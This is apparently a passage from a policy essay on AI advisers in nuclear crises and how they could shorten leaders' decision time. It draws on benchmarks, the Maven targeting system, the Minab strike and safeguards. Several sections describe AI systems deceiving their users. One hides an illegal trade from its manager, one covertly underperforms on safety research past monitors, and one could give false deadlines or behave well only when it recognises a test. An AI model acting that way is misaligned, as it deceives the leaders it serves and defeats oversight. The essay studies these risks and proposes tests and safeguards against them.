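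Responding to the reminder helped the agents because reaching a deal before time runs out is usually a success in a negotiation. An AI adviser that responded to urgent language in the same way could repeat the alarmed tone of field reports in its advice to the leader. Staff could test for this before a crisis by giving the AI the same facts and times in calm and in urgent wording, and comparing its recommendations.

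### Models asked for a recommendation

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), published in August by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested models in a role closer to that of an adviser. It asked eight models to recommend what a state should do in 151 scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about a crisis or conflict, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers asked every version of each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

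The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of their answers to the crisis questions, but between 8% and 23% of answers, depending on the model, recommended either threatening or using them. That share also varied with the state the model was advising, averaging about 10% for the United States and 31% for North Korea.

To see how the models reacted to pressure, the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. When the added text mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's recommendations changed significantly.

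GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and pressure seems to have affected it far less in the benchmark than in Payne's games. The benchmark posed one question at a time, so the model never spent many turns losing, and the added sentences raised the stakes without giving a deadline. Either difference could explain the gap, as could the model's role, which was leader in Payne's games and adviser in the benchmark. Payne's results alone are therefore not enough to predict how an AI adviser would behave, and the benchmark results are not grounds for reassurance because the test left out the deadline.

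The added sentences also described a threat to survival and introduced a nuclear strike as a possible response. Jensen and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of the two. The second effect resembles the one found in experiments on people, where adding a nuclear strike to the list of options raised support for nuclear use.

The same model often gave different advice when the researchers repeated a question. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something non-nuclear in others. DeepSeek did this for 42% of the questions. A leader who asked only once might get a nuclear recommendation that the same system would not give if asked again.

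An aide could ask a model the same question several times in much less time than it takes to brief a president, and disagreement among the answers would be a good reason not to rely on them. Agreement would be less informative, because a model can be consistently wrong, and a misaligned one could steer leaders toward the same choice every time. In the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on crisis questions. It recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

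Like the papers on the virtual desk in The Nuclear Biscuit, the benchmark's list of options was incomplete. It didn't include asking for more information, consulting allies or signalling privately to the adversary. The researchers repeated a small sample of questions with "none of the above" added, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about crises. Most of the alternatives they proposed, across all the benchmark's topics, combined listed options or attached conditions to them. The models could always choose not to escalate, but that choice could have meant either waiting for a radar report or backing down. The benchmark therefore reveals little about whether a model would suggest buying time.

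The benchmark also has no human comparison, so a nuclear recommendation rate of 10% could be higher or lower than a typical general's. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts in an earlier wargame about a US-China crisis, but that game had no nuclear options. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that small changes to the scenario affected the models' answers.

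### Reducing escalation with simple instructions

If a few sentences can make a model's advice more aggressive, others might make it less aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested this idea with Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training. The study adapted an earlier wargame in which the model played eight countries over 14 simulated days. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

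The most effective change was adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words for the model to think privately about ways to calm the situation before it acted. This lowered the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and the model stopped taking nuclear actions. Asking the model to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking an adversary lowered the score by 28%. Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered it by only about 8%.

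The researchers also lowered the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are. Turning it down almost to zero cut the average score by 48% and made the games more alike. The benchmark ran every model at a temperature of 1, so a lower setting might also reduce the disagreement between repeated answers.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results support the narrower claim that careless instructions can make a model look more dangerous than it has to be. They tested one small model, starting from a peaceful situation, and never gave it a deadline. Escalation still increased over the 14 days, although it ended about 40% lower than without the changes. They didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so they can't say whether the calmer decisions were better.

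An instruction to look for ways to calm a crisis is worth adding to an AI adviser because it takes almost no effort, but it relies on the model actually following it. It also gives anyone who can edit the instructions a great deal of influence over the advice. The military would need to control those edits as carefully as changes to the warning software, and retest the system after each one. Leaders should also know about the instruction, since an AI that has been given it is not neutral either.

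### Would a model mislead its own user?

In the experiments so far, the models had no known reason to hurry the person they were advising. A misaligned AI would have one, and would need to hurry the leader without the leader noticing.

Payne's models often misled their opponents. When Claude Sonnet 4 chose an action between 200 and 500 on Payne's scale, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. But the game encouraged bluffing by requiring a public announcement and a separate private action, and the models had no user to advise. These bluffs against opponents are therefore poor evidence that a model would deceive its own side.

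There is some evidence of models misleading the people they work for. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4, a much older model, act as a stock trader whose company was under pressure to perform. It often traded on an illegal tip and then usually hid the reason for the trade from its manager. It did this less often when the researchers reduced the pressure.

OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The company's monitoring systems mostly failed to detect this.

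A leader whose AI adviser quietly did worse work would face a similar problem, because work that is merely incomplete looks much like honest work. An AI that wanted a quick launch could search poorly for ways to give the leader more time, then report that it had found none. But underperforming on a research task is very different from giving a president a false deadline, and OpenAI's finding is not evidence that the model wanted to influence a decision about war.

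No published study appears to have tested an AI that shortens a leader's deliberation on purpose. Asif and colleagues tested urgent wording on people but did not report how quickly participants decided. Marusich and colleagues reported decision times, but their AI gave honest explanations. Payne gave models deadlines, but the models did not advise a leader.

Researchers could test the models without human participants. They could give a model a simulated crisis in which they know the decision window for every option, ask it to brief a leader, and check whether it states each deadline correctly and includes the options that buy time. Some versions could give the model a reason to prefer a quick decision, such as a reward for finishing early. If the model then stated shorter deadlines or left out the options that buy time, it would be unsafe to use as an adviser. A good result would be weaker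 evidence that the model is safe, because it might have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

Researchers could test whether officials notice an AI adviser hurrying them by running a simulated crisis in which some officials get an ordinary adviser and others get one secretly designed to hurry them, then explaining the deception afterwards. They would need to record when each official decided, which claims the official checked and whether anyone on the staff challenged the deadline. They could also test one of the simplest safeguards by letting half of the teams consult a list of deadlines prepared before the crisis.

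## How close advisory AI is to nuclear leaders, and what it does to decision time

No public evidence shows that a language model like the ones in these experiments advises any leader on nuclear weapons. Older, simpler kinds of AI already help produce American missile warnings, and in 2026 newer kinds helped staff choose targets in a conventional war. Most details of nuclear systems are secret, so armed forces may be using more AI than is publicly known.

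### What the United States uses, is building and has only discussed

In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, brought together 30 people from government, universities and research groups to discuss AI in NC3. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), records broad agreement that AI was already part of the system, mainly in early warning and signals processing. At least some of this is "classic" AI, software that follows rules written by people, and its uses include combining warning data from several command centres. It was unclear whether the government was considering generative AI, the kind that writes text, for any part of NC3.

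Newer software for the warning system is planned or in development. Agahi describes radars that detect and track possible missiles semi-automatically, while people interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and identify connections that analysts might miss.

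| Status | Uses of AI in or near American NC3 |
|---|---|
| In use | Combining warning data; semi-automatic missile tracking; sifting signals intelligence |
| In development | Removing false missile tracks; linking satellite, radar and other intelligence; cybersecurity for NC3 |
| Only proposed | Matching a launch to known infrared signatures; spotting faulty sensors; predicting an adversary's behaviour; drafting nuclear options |

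The uses that would most directly affect a leader's deliberation are all in the last row. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, behind planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The Federation of American Scientists points out that much of the American nuclear system is also too old to run modern AI. Participants in its workshop thought that language models might arrive sooner in related activities such as training, war games and intelligence. Exercises written by AI could train leaders to hurry, even if the AI were never used in a real crisis.

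Jon Wolfsthal, who directs the federation's work on global risk, says his team could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to bring AI into NC3 (Hirsh, 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*). Experts told Hirsh they were more troubled by how hard it had become to keep decisions about nuclear targets and escalation separate from conventional ones. An AI that commanders adopted for conventional war might therefore influence a nuclear decision without anyone having approved it for that purpose.

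Less is known about China and Russia. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), Peter W. Singer, a political scientist who writes about military technology, cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces. None involved AI for nuclear decisions. This is some evidence that China has no such programme, but an army is unlikely to advertise its most sensitive nuclear work. The Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US defence department, writes that China is building military AI while declining to define its limits.

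Leaders may feel they have less time when they don't know how the other side's systems work. The federation's workshop warned that governments might assume the worst, such as that an adversary has connected its warning system to an automatic launch. A leader who believed this would expect retaliation within minutes of any mistake, and an advisory AI trained on such assumptions could present them as facts.

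### Maven and the pace of the war in Iran

The best public evidence of AI speeding up a military staff comes from Maven, a targeting system the United States used in its 2026 war with Iran. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. The journalist Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that it grew into a digital map of the whole battlefield, a change that was controversial within the team. The software company Palantir builds the current version, which includes Anthropic's Claude model. According to *AI at War*, a newsletter article, Palantir has demonstrated that the system can draft courses of action and answer a commander's questions in conversation.

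That is close to the advisory AI that might one day serve a nuclear leader. The same article reports that all American combatant commands now have Maven. Strategic Command is one of them, although this doesn't mean its staff use Maven for nuclear planning.

The Iran war began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The public accounts don't make clear how many of the targets struck had been suggested by the AI.

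A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have spent longer than that on each target, because many people can work at the same time and planners had prepared some of the targets before the war. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take 167 hours, which 21 people could finish in one eight-hour shift. The pace of the strikes therefore left room for careful review, and the main dispute about what happened in Minab is whether the review was careful.

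### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Agahi puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The Los Angeles Times, as summarized by The Decoder, traced the strike to old records. It reported that the United States had classified the building as a naval facility before it became a school. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. If this account is right, the decisive mistakes came years before the war, and a slower campaign could have ended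 in the same strike.

CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television summary of American reporting, gives AI a larger role. It says Pentagon investigators blamed the strike on poor intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan summary of Bloomberg's investigation, adds that staff cuts contributed and that the military used AI for work that had taken analysts hours.

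The two accounts are compatible, since bad records could have put the school on the list and misplaced trust in Maven could have kept it there. They differ over how much the AI mattered. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that doesn't settle how much the AI mattered, because a person who sees only what Maven displays and thinks it has already checked for stale data has little reason to look further.

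The Pentagon could resolve some of this but has not. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed people involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers pressed it in July to release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but they were still secret on 26 November, according to Newsweek. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he did not know what part Claude had played, if any (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

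It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The public does not know how long anyone looked at the school site before approving the strike, which is the most useful fact for judging whether speed was to blame. Until that is known, Minab is better evidence that no one was clearly assigned a check than that people decided too fast.

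### From a targeting staff to a head of state

Faster targeting is weak evidence of how long a president would think before ordering a nuclear strike. Central Command can speed up targeting by adding software and people, because a hundred officers can work on a hundred targets at once, but no one can divide a president's decision this way. A president would also face that decision once, with every adviser focused on it, while a targeting officer may be approving the sixtieth target of a shift.

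Singer adds that nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance. Maven instead helps find a launcher that moved an hour ago and hit it before it moves again. The contrast is less complete than he suggests, because Strategic Command also has to consider Russian and Chinese missiles that move by road, but it holds for most of the decision a president would make.

The war in Iran is more informative about what organisations do with the time that AI saves. Commanders appear to have used it to strike more targets rather than to spend longer on each one. A nuclear decision has no long list of targets waiting for approval, so the leader could use the minutes saved to deliberate, but an ambitious staff might equally use them to brief more options or ask for the decision earlier. A government that wants AI to lengthen deliberation has to write that into its procedures.

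AI can also leave the opposing leader less time to decide. Suppose a nuclear-armed country came under attack at the pace of the first day in Iran. Within hours, its leader could lose radars, command posts and some nuclear missile launchers, perhaps without the attacker intending to threaten its nuclear forces. Even with excellent advisers, that leader would feel pressure to decide early. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war did not test this.

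Faster warning can set off a similar chain of reactions. RSIS (2026), a commentary from a research school in Singapore, argues that irrational leaders are less of a concern than prudent ones who take visible precautions before they are confident what a warning means. The adversary reacts to the precautions, and the leader then has to interpret that reaction as well. An AI that gives a warning three minutes sooner helps only if no one moves forces during those three minutes.

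### Would a leader defer to an AI?

Singer thinks the fear of AI in nuclear decisions is misplaced. His AI Frontiers article gives technical reasons, such as the absence of training data from real nuclear wars and the risk that an enemy could feed the system misleading inputs, but his main argument is political. He argues that presidents are confident in their own judgement. They would not let a machine pick a Supreme Court justice, so they would hardly let one decide on a nuclear launch or follow its advice against their own view. He considers authoritarian leaders even less willing to share power.

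Singer's argument is persuasive about handing over the decision itself. No government is known to have done so, and voters would punish an elected leader who proposed it. But governments may have some incentive to automate. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A government that wanted its threats believed might therefore accept more automation than Singer considers politically possible.

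His argument is weaker on advice because it covers only a leader who knowingly consults an AI and one who has delegated the decision beforehand. A misaligned AI can influence the decision without either. A confident president can reject all machine advice on principle and still decide within six minutes because a trusted general, repeating an AI's estimate, said that was all the time available. The president's confidence offers no protection in that case, and it may do harm if it discourages questions.

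Slovic and Lin (2026) focus on this indirect influence in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argue that current systems could speed up an escalation without launching anything, recommending a strike or intending harm, because warnings, images and interpretations can arrive faster than people can digest them. Their hypothetical exercise begins with an AI detecting that mobile missile launchers are moving. The detection is correct, but a worried official reads the movement as a possible preparation, and the crisis advances.

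They also describe two human weaknesses that more accurate AI would not fix. One is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. The other is limited attention. In a crisis, a leader can become absorbed in stopping an attack or saving troops, while ruined harvests and collapsed hospitals seem remote. An urgent stream of accurate reports about incoming missiles would worsen that imbalance.

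Slovic and Lin have much better evidence for the psychology than for the effect of AI. They rely on the survey about a war with Iran in which support for a nuclear strike depended on which strikes people had seen. The survey supports their claim that true information can lead to a bad judgement, but it involved no AI and no time limit, so their claim about speed is still a forecast.

Singer's position is closer to Slovic and Lin's than their titles suggest. He also thinks that AI makes nuclear war more likely, through arms races, misperception and weapons that leave less time to respond. He notes that fake images made with AI have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, so AI can influence leaders even when nobody defers to it. They disagree about what to do. Slovic and Lin want institutions that protect leaders from their own impulses when AI adds to the pressure.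 Singer would put effort into regulating hypersonic missiles, which he says cut the decision window to less than ten minutes. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Tracy and Wright's finding that satellites detect a hypersonic glider's launch as early as any other missile's.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

An incident in spring 2026 is the closest thing to a test of whether AI can influence a major decision through staff alone. During the war with Iran, the American military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

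The claim had come from a chatbot, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at Special Operations Command had given the chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest. It combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and nothing in the format showed that the conclusion came from a chatbot.

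Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". The story relies on four unnamed people, and the Pentagon didn't respond to questions about it. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

Nobody in this account deferred to an AI in Singer's sense. The officers who prepared the operation were responding to what looked like a colleague's report, so their opinion of chatbots didn't matter. Boarding a Chinese ship is far less serious than a nuclear launch, and it isn't public whether the president was involved. But Shanahan had worried about this same path, in which a machine's output passes through an analyst into a formatted report and then leads to military action. In this case, it took only one analyst,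 who had no bad intent.

Staff also stopped the operation, which counts in favour of keeping people between an AI and a leader. They had time because ships are slow. A missile warning would leave the same staff a few minutes to trace a claim to its source, and they would first need a reason to check it. Schuler reports that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. Labelling every AI-derived statement would save most of that search, if the label stayed attached when someone copied the statement into another document. A leader could read the label in seconds and see which parts of a briefing came from AI.

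### Could better warning give leaders more time?

In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) takes the more hopeful view. AI can recognise patterns in sensor data faster than people can, so it could detect an attack sooner and give a leader more time to decide or to calm the crisis. She argues that if AI in early warning can extend decision time, it could greatly reduce the risk of escalation by mistake.

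AI would probably give leaders a few more minutes at most. In the earlier time budget for a land-based attack, crews took three minutes over their first assessment, and the decision window for silo missiles was fourteen and a half minutes. An AI that helped crews finish in one minute would extend the window to sixteen and a half. In the submarine attack, where the deadline for a useful order passed before the briefing started, the president would gain a window of a minute and a half. Software cannot make radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon, so a leader who wanted radar confirmation would wait as long as before.

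Gaining two minutes matters when leaders have so little time, but an adviser who stated a deadline two minutes too early would cancel that gain, and the leader would have no sign of the error. The Federation of American Scientists reports a related worry from its workshop, that AI meant to lengthen the decision window could shorten deliberation because its analyses encourage people to decide faster. Nobody has measured this effect in a nuclear setting, but it is consistent with laboratory evidence that a faster pace makes people feel rushed.

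AI might do more good by preventing false alarms than by delivering warnings faster. If Northrop Grumman's software works, staff will spend less time on objects that are not missiles, and leaders will be less likely to receive a false warning. But dismissing a real missile would be a serious error, and it would be hard to test for. Messmer points out that there is little data from nuclear crises to train on, and that peacetime data may be a poor guide to a crisis. A system could perform well through years of routine satellite launches and test flights, then misread an adversary that had dispersed its forces and was jamming sensors.

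A good peacetime record could also make staff less watchful. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a period early in the life of many technologies when people overestimate them and so look less carefully for errors. Such shared over-confidence could do great harm when the technology is a program that identifies missile launches.

Governments can also gain time without AI. The federation recommends comparing any AI proposal with simpler upgrades and with changes to organisation or doctrine, such as de-alerting, before adopting it. That order seems reasonable. A rule that the president's briefing must begin with the longest available deadline would cost almost nothing and could free more time than speeding up analysis by two minutes.

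### Which safeguards would catch a false deadline

Officials have focused mostly on who, or what, may order a launch. The table compares what four safeguards could do about an AI that gives a false warning or a false deadline.

| Safeguard | Protects human launch authority | Catches a false warning | Catches a false deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-control pledges | Yes | No | No |
| Fail-safe reviews | Yes | Some faults, before a crisis | Some faults, before a crisis |
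| Independent sensors | No | Usually | Only if it rests on a wrong flight time |
| Deadline calculated by separate staff | No | No | Yes, once missiles are in flight |

Four of the five long-established nuclear powers, all except Russia, have declared that people must control nuclear decisions. China did so in November 2024 in an agreement with the United States. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step, and Messmer wants every nuclear-armed state to make the same promise. Singer thinks the promise required little of either president, since neither would have considered giving up the decision anyway. According to the federation, the governments have not agreed on what human control means in practice.

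American law has the same gap. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 sets a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It refers to the functioning of weapons, the validation of orders, and "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". These all concern what happens after a president has decided. A president could launch at minute three because of a false deadline without violating either the law or the agreement with China. The 2022 policy review also covered actions that inform the decision, but it was only a statement of policy.

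The pledges are still worth having because they rule out letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which would be worse than letting it give bad advice. Governments could extend the pledges by promising to tell their own leaders which parts of a nuclear briefing come from AI. Other countries couldn't verify that promise, but each leader would have a selfish reason to insist on it.

Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) defines fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It argues that pledges of human control are not enough if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI has shortened the timeline so much that people need it to keep up. Reviewers could run an old false alarm through a system and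 compare each deadline it gives with the true one. This would expose a display that counts down to the loss of the missile silos but leaves out the submarines that could still retaliate afterwards.

A review happens before a crisis, though, and describes the software as it was that day, while companies now replace their models every few months. The Nuclear Threat Initiative itself warns that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that systems behave as designed or that testing can validate them. A misaligned AI that recognised it was being reviewed could give correct deadlines throughout the review. Reviewers would learn more by examining the procedure around the AI, including what would happen on the conference call if its deadline were wrong.

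Independent sensors offer protection during the crisis. Requiring satellites and radar to agree has ended several false alarms, and it would expose a false AI report of an attack. It would also expose a deadline based on the wrong launch point, because radar crews can estimate the time of impact themselves. But it would not catch a deadline that is correct for the silos and wrong for everything else, because the sensors would confirm every fact behind it.

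The people who compare satellite and radar data also need to receive each separately. If one program combines the two and shows a single result, a fault in that program can make them appear to agree. Officers exposed the June 1980 error by telephoning the people who could see the original data, and they should still be able to do so when an AI combines sensor data.

A few officers could calculate the launch deadline without the AI, using a launch point and track that sensor crews gave them by voice. For silo missiles, they would take the expected time of impact and subtract the time needed to carry out an order. If they expect impact at minute 30 and need seven minutes, the last useful order comes at minute 23. If the AI had told the leader minute 17, the six-minute difference would be obvious, and nobody would have to work out whether the AI was misaligned or merely wrong. The officers would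 also tell the leader that the submarines have no launch deadline. If restraint was also listed as an option, the leader would then know how long that option stayed open.

The officers should finish their own estimate before they see the AI's. If they saw the AI's figure first and gave it as much weight as the hurried participants did in the pathology experiment, they would move their answer from minute 23 to about minute 20. The officers could also make mistakes. If they set the deadline too late, the country might lose its silo missiles, which is serious, but its submarines could still retaliate. A named officer also has to be responsible for announcing any disagreement. At Central Command, some staff thought Maven would flag bad data, while Palantir thought that was someone else's job.

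This calculation isn't possible in a slower crisis, because there is no moment of impact to subtract from. If an AI predicts that the adversary will fire by tomorrow morning, separate staff can only ask what evidence supports the prediction and what the country would lose by waiting another twelve hours. They could also keep a record of the AI's earlier forecasts. If it had predicted an attack on each of the past three days, the leader ought to be told that before hearing the fourth day's forecast. The record wouldn't prove the new forecast wrong, since the adversary might have postponed an attack, but it would give the leader a reason to ask what had changed.
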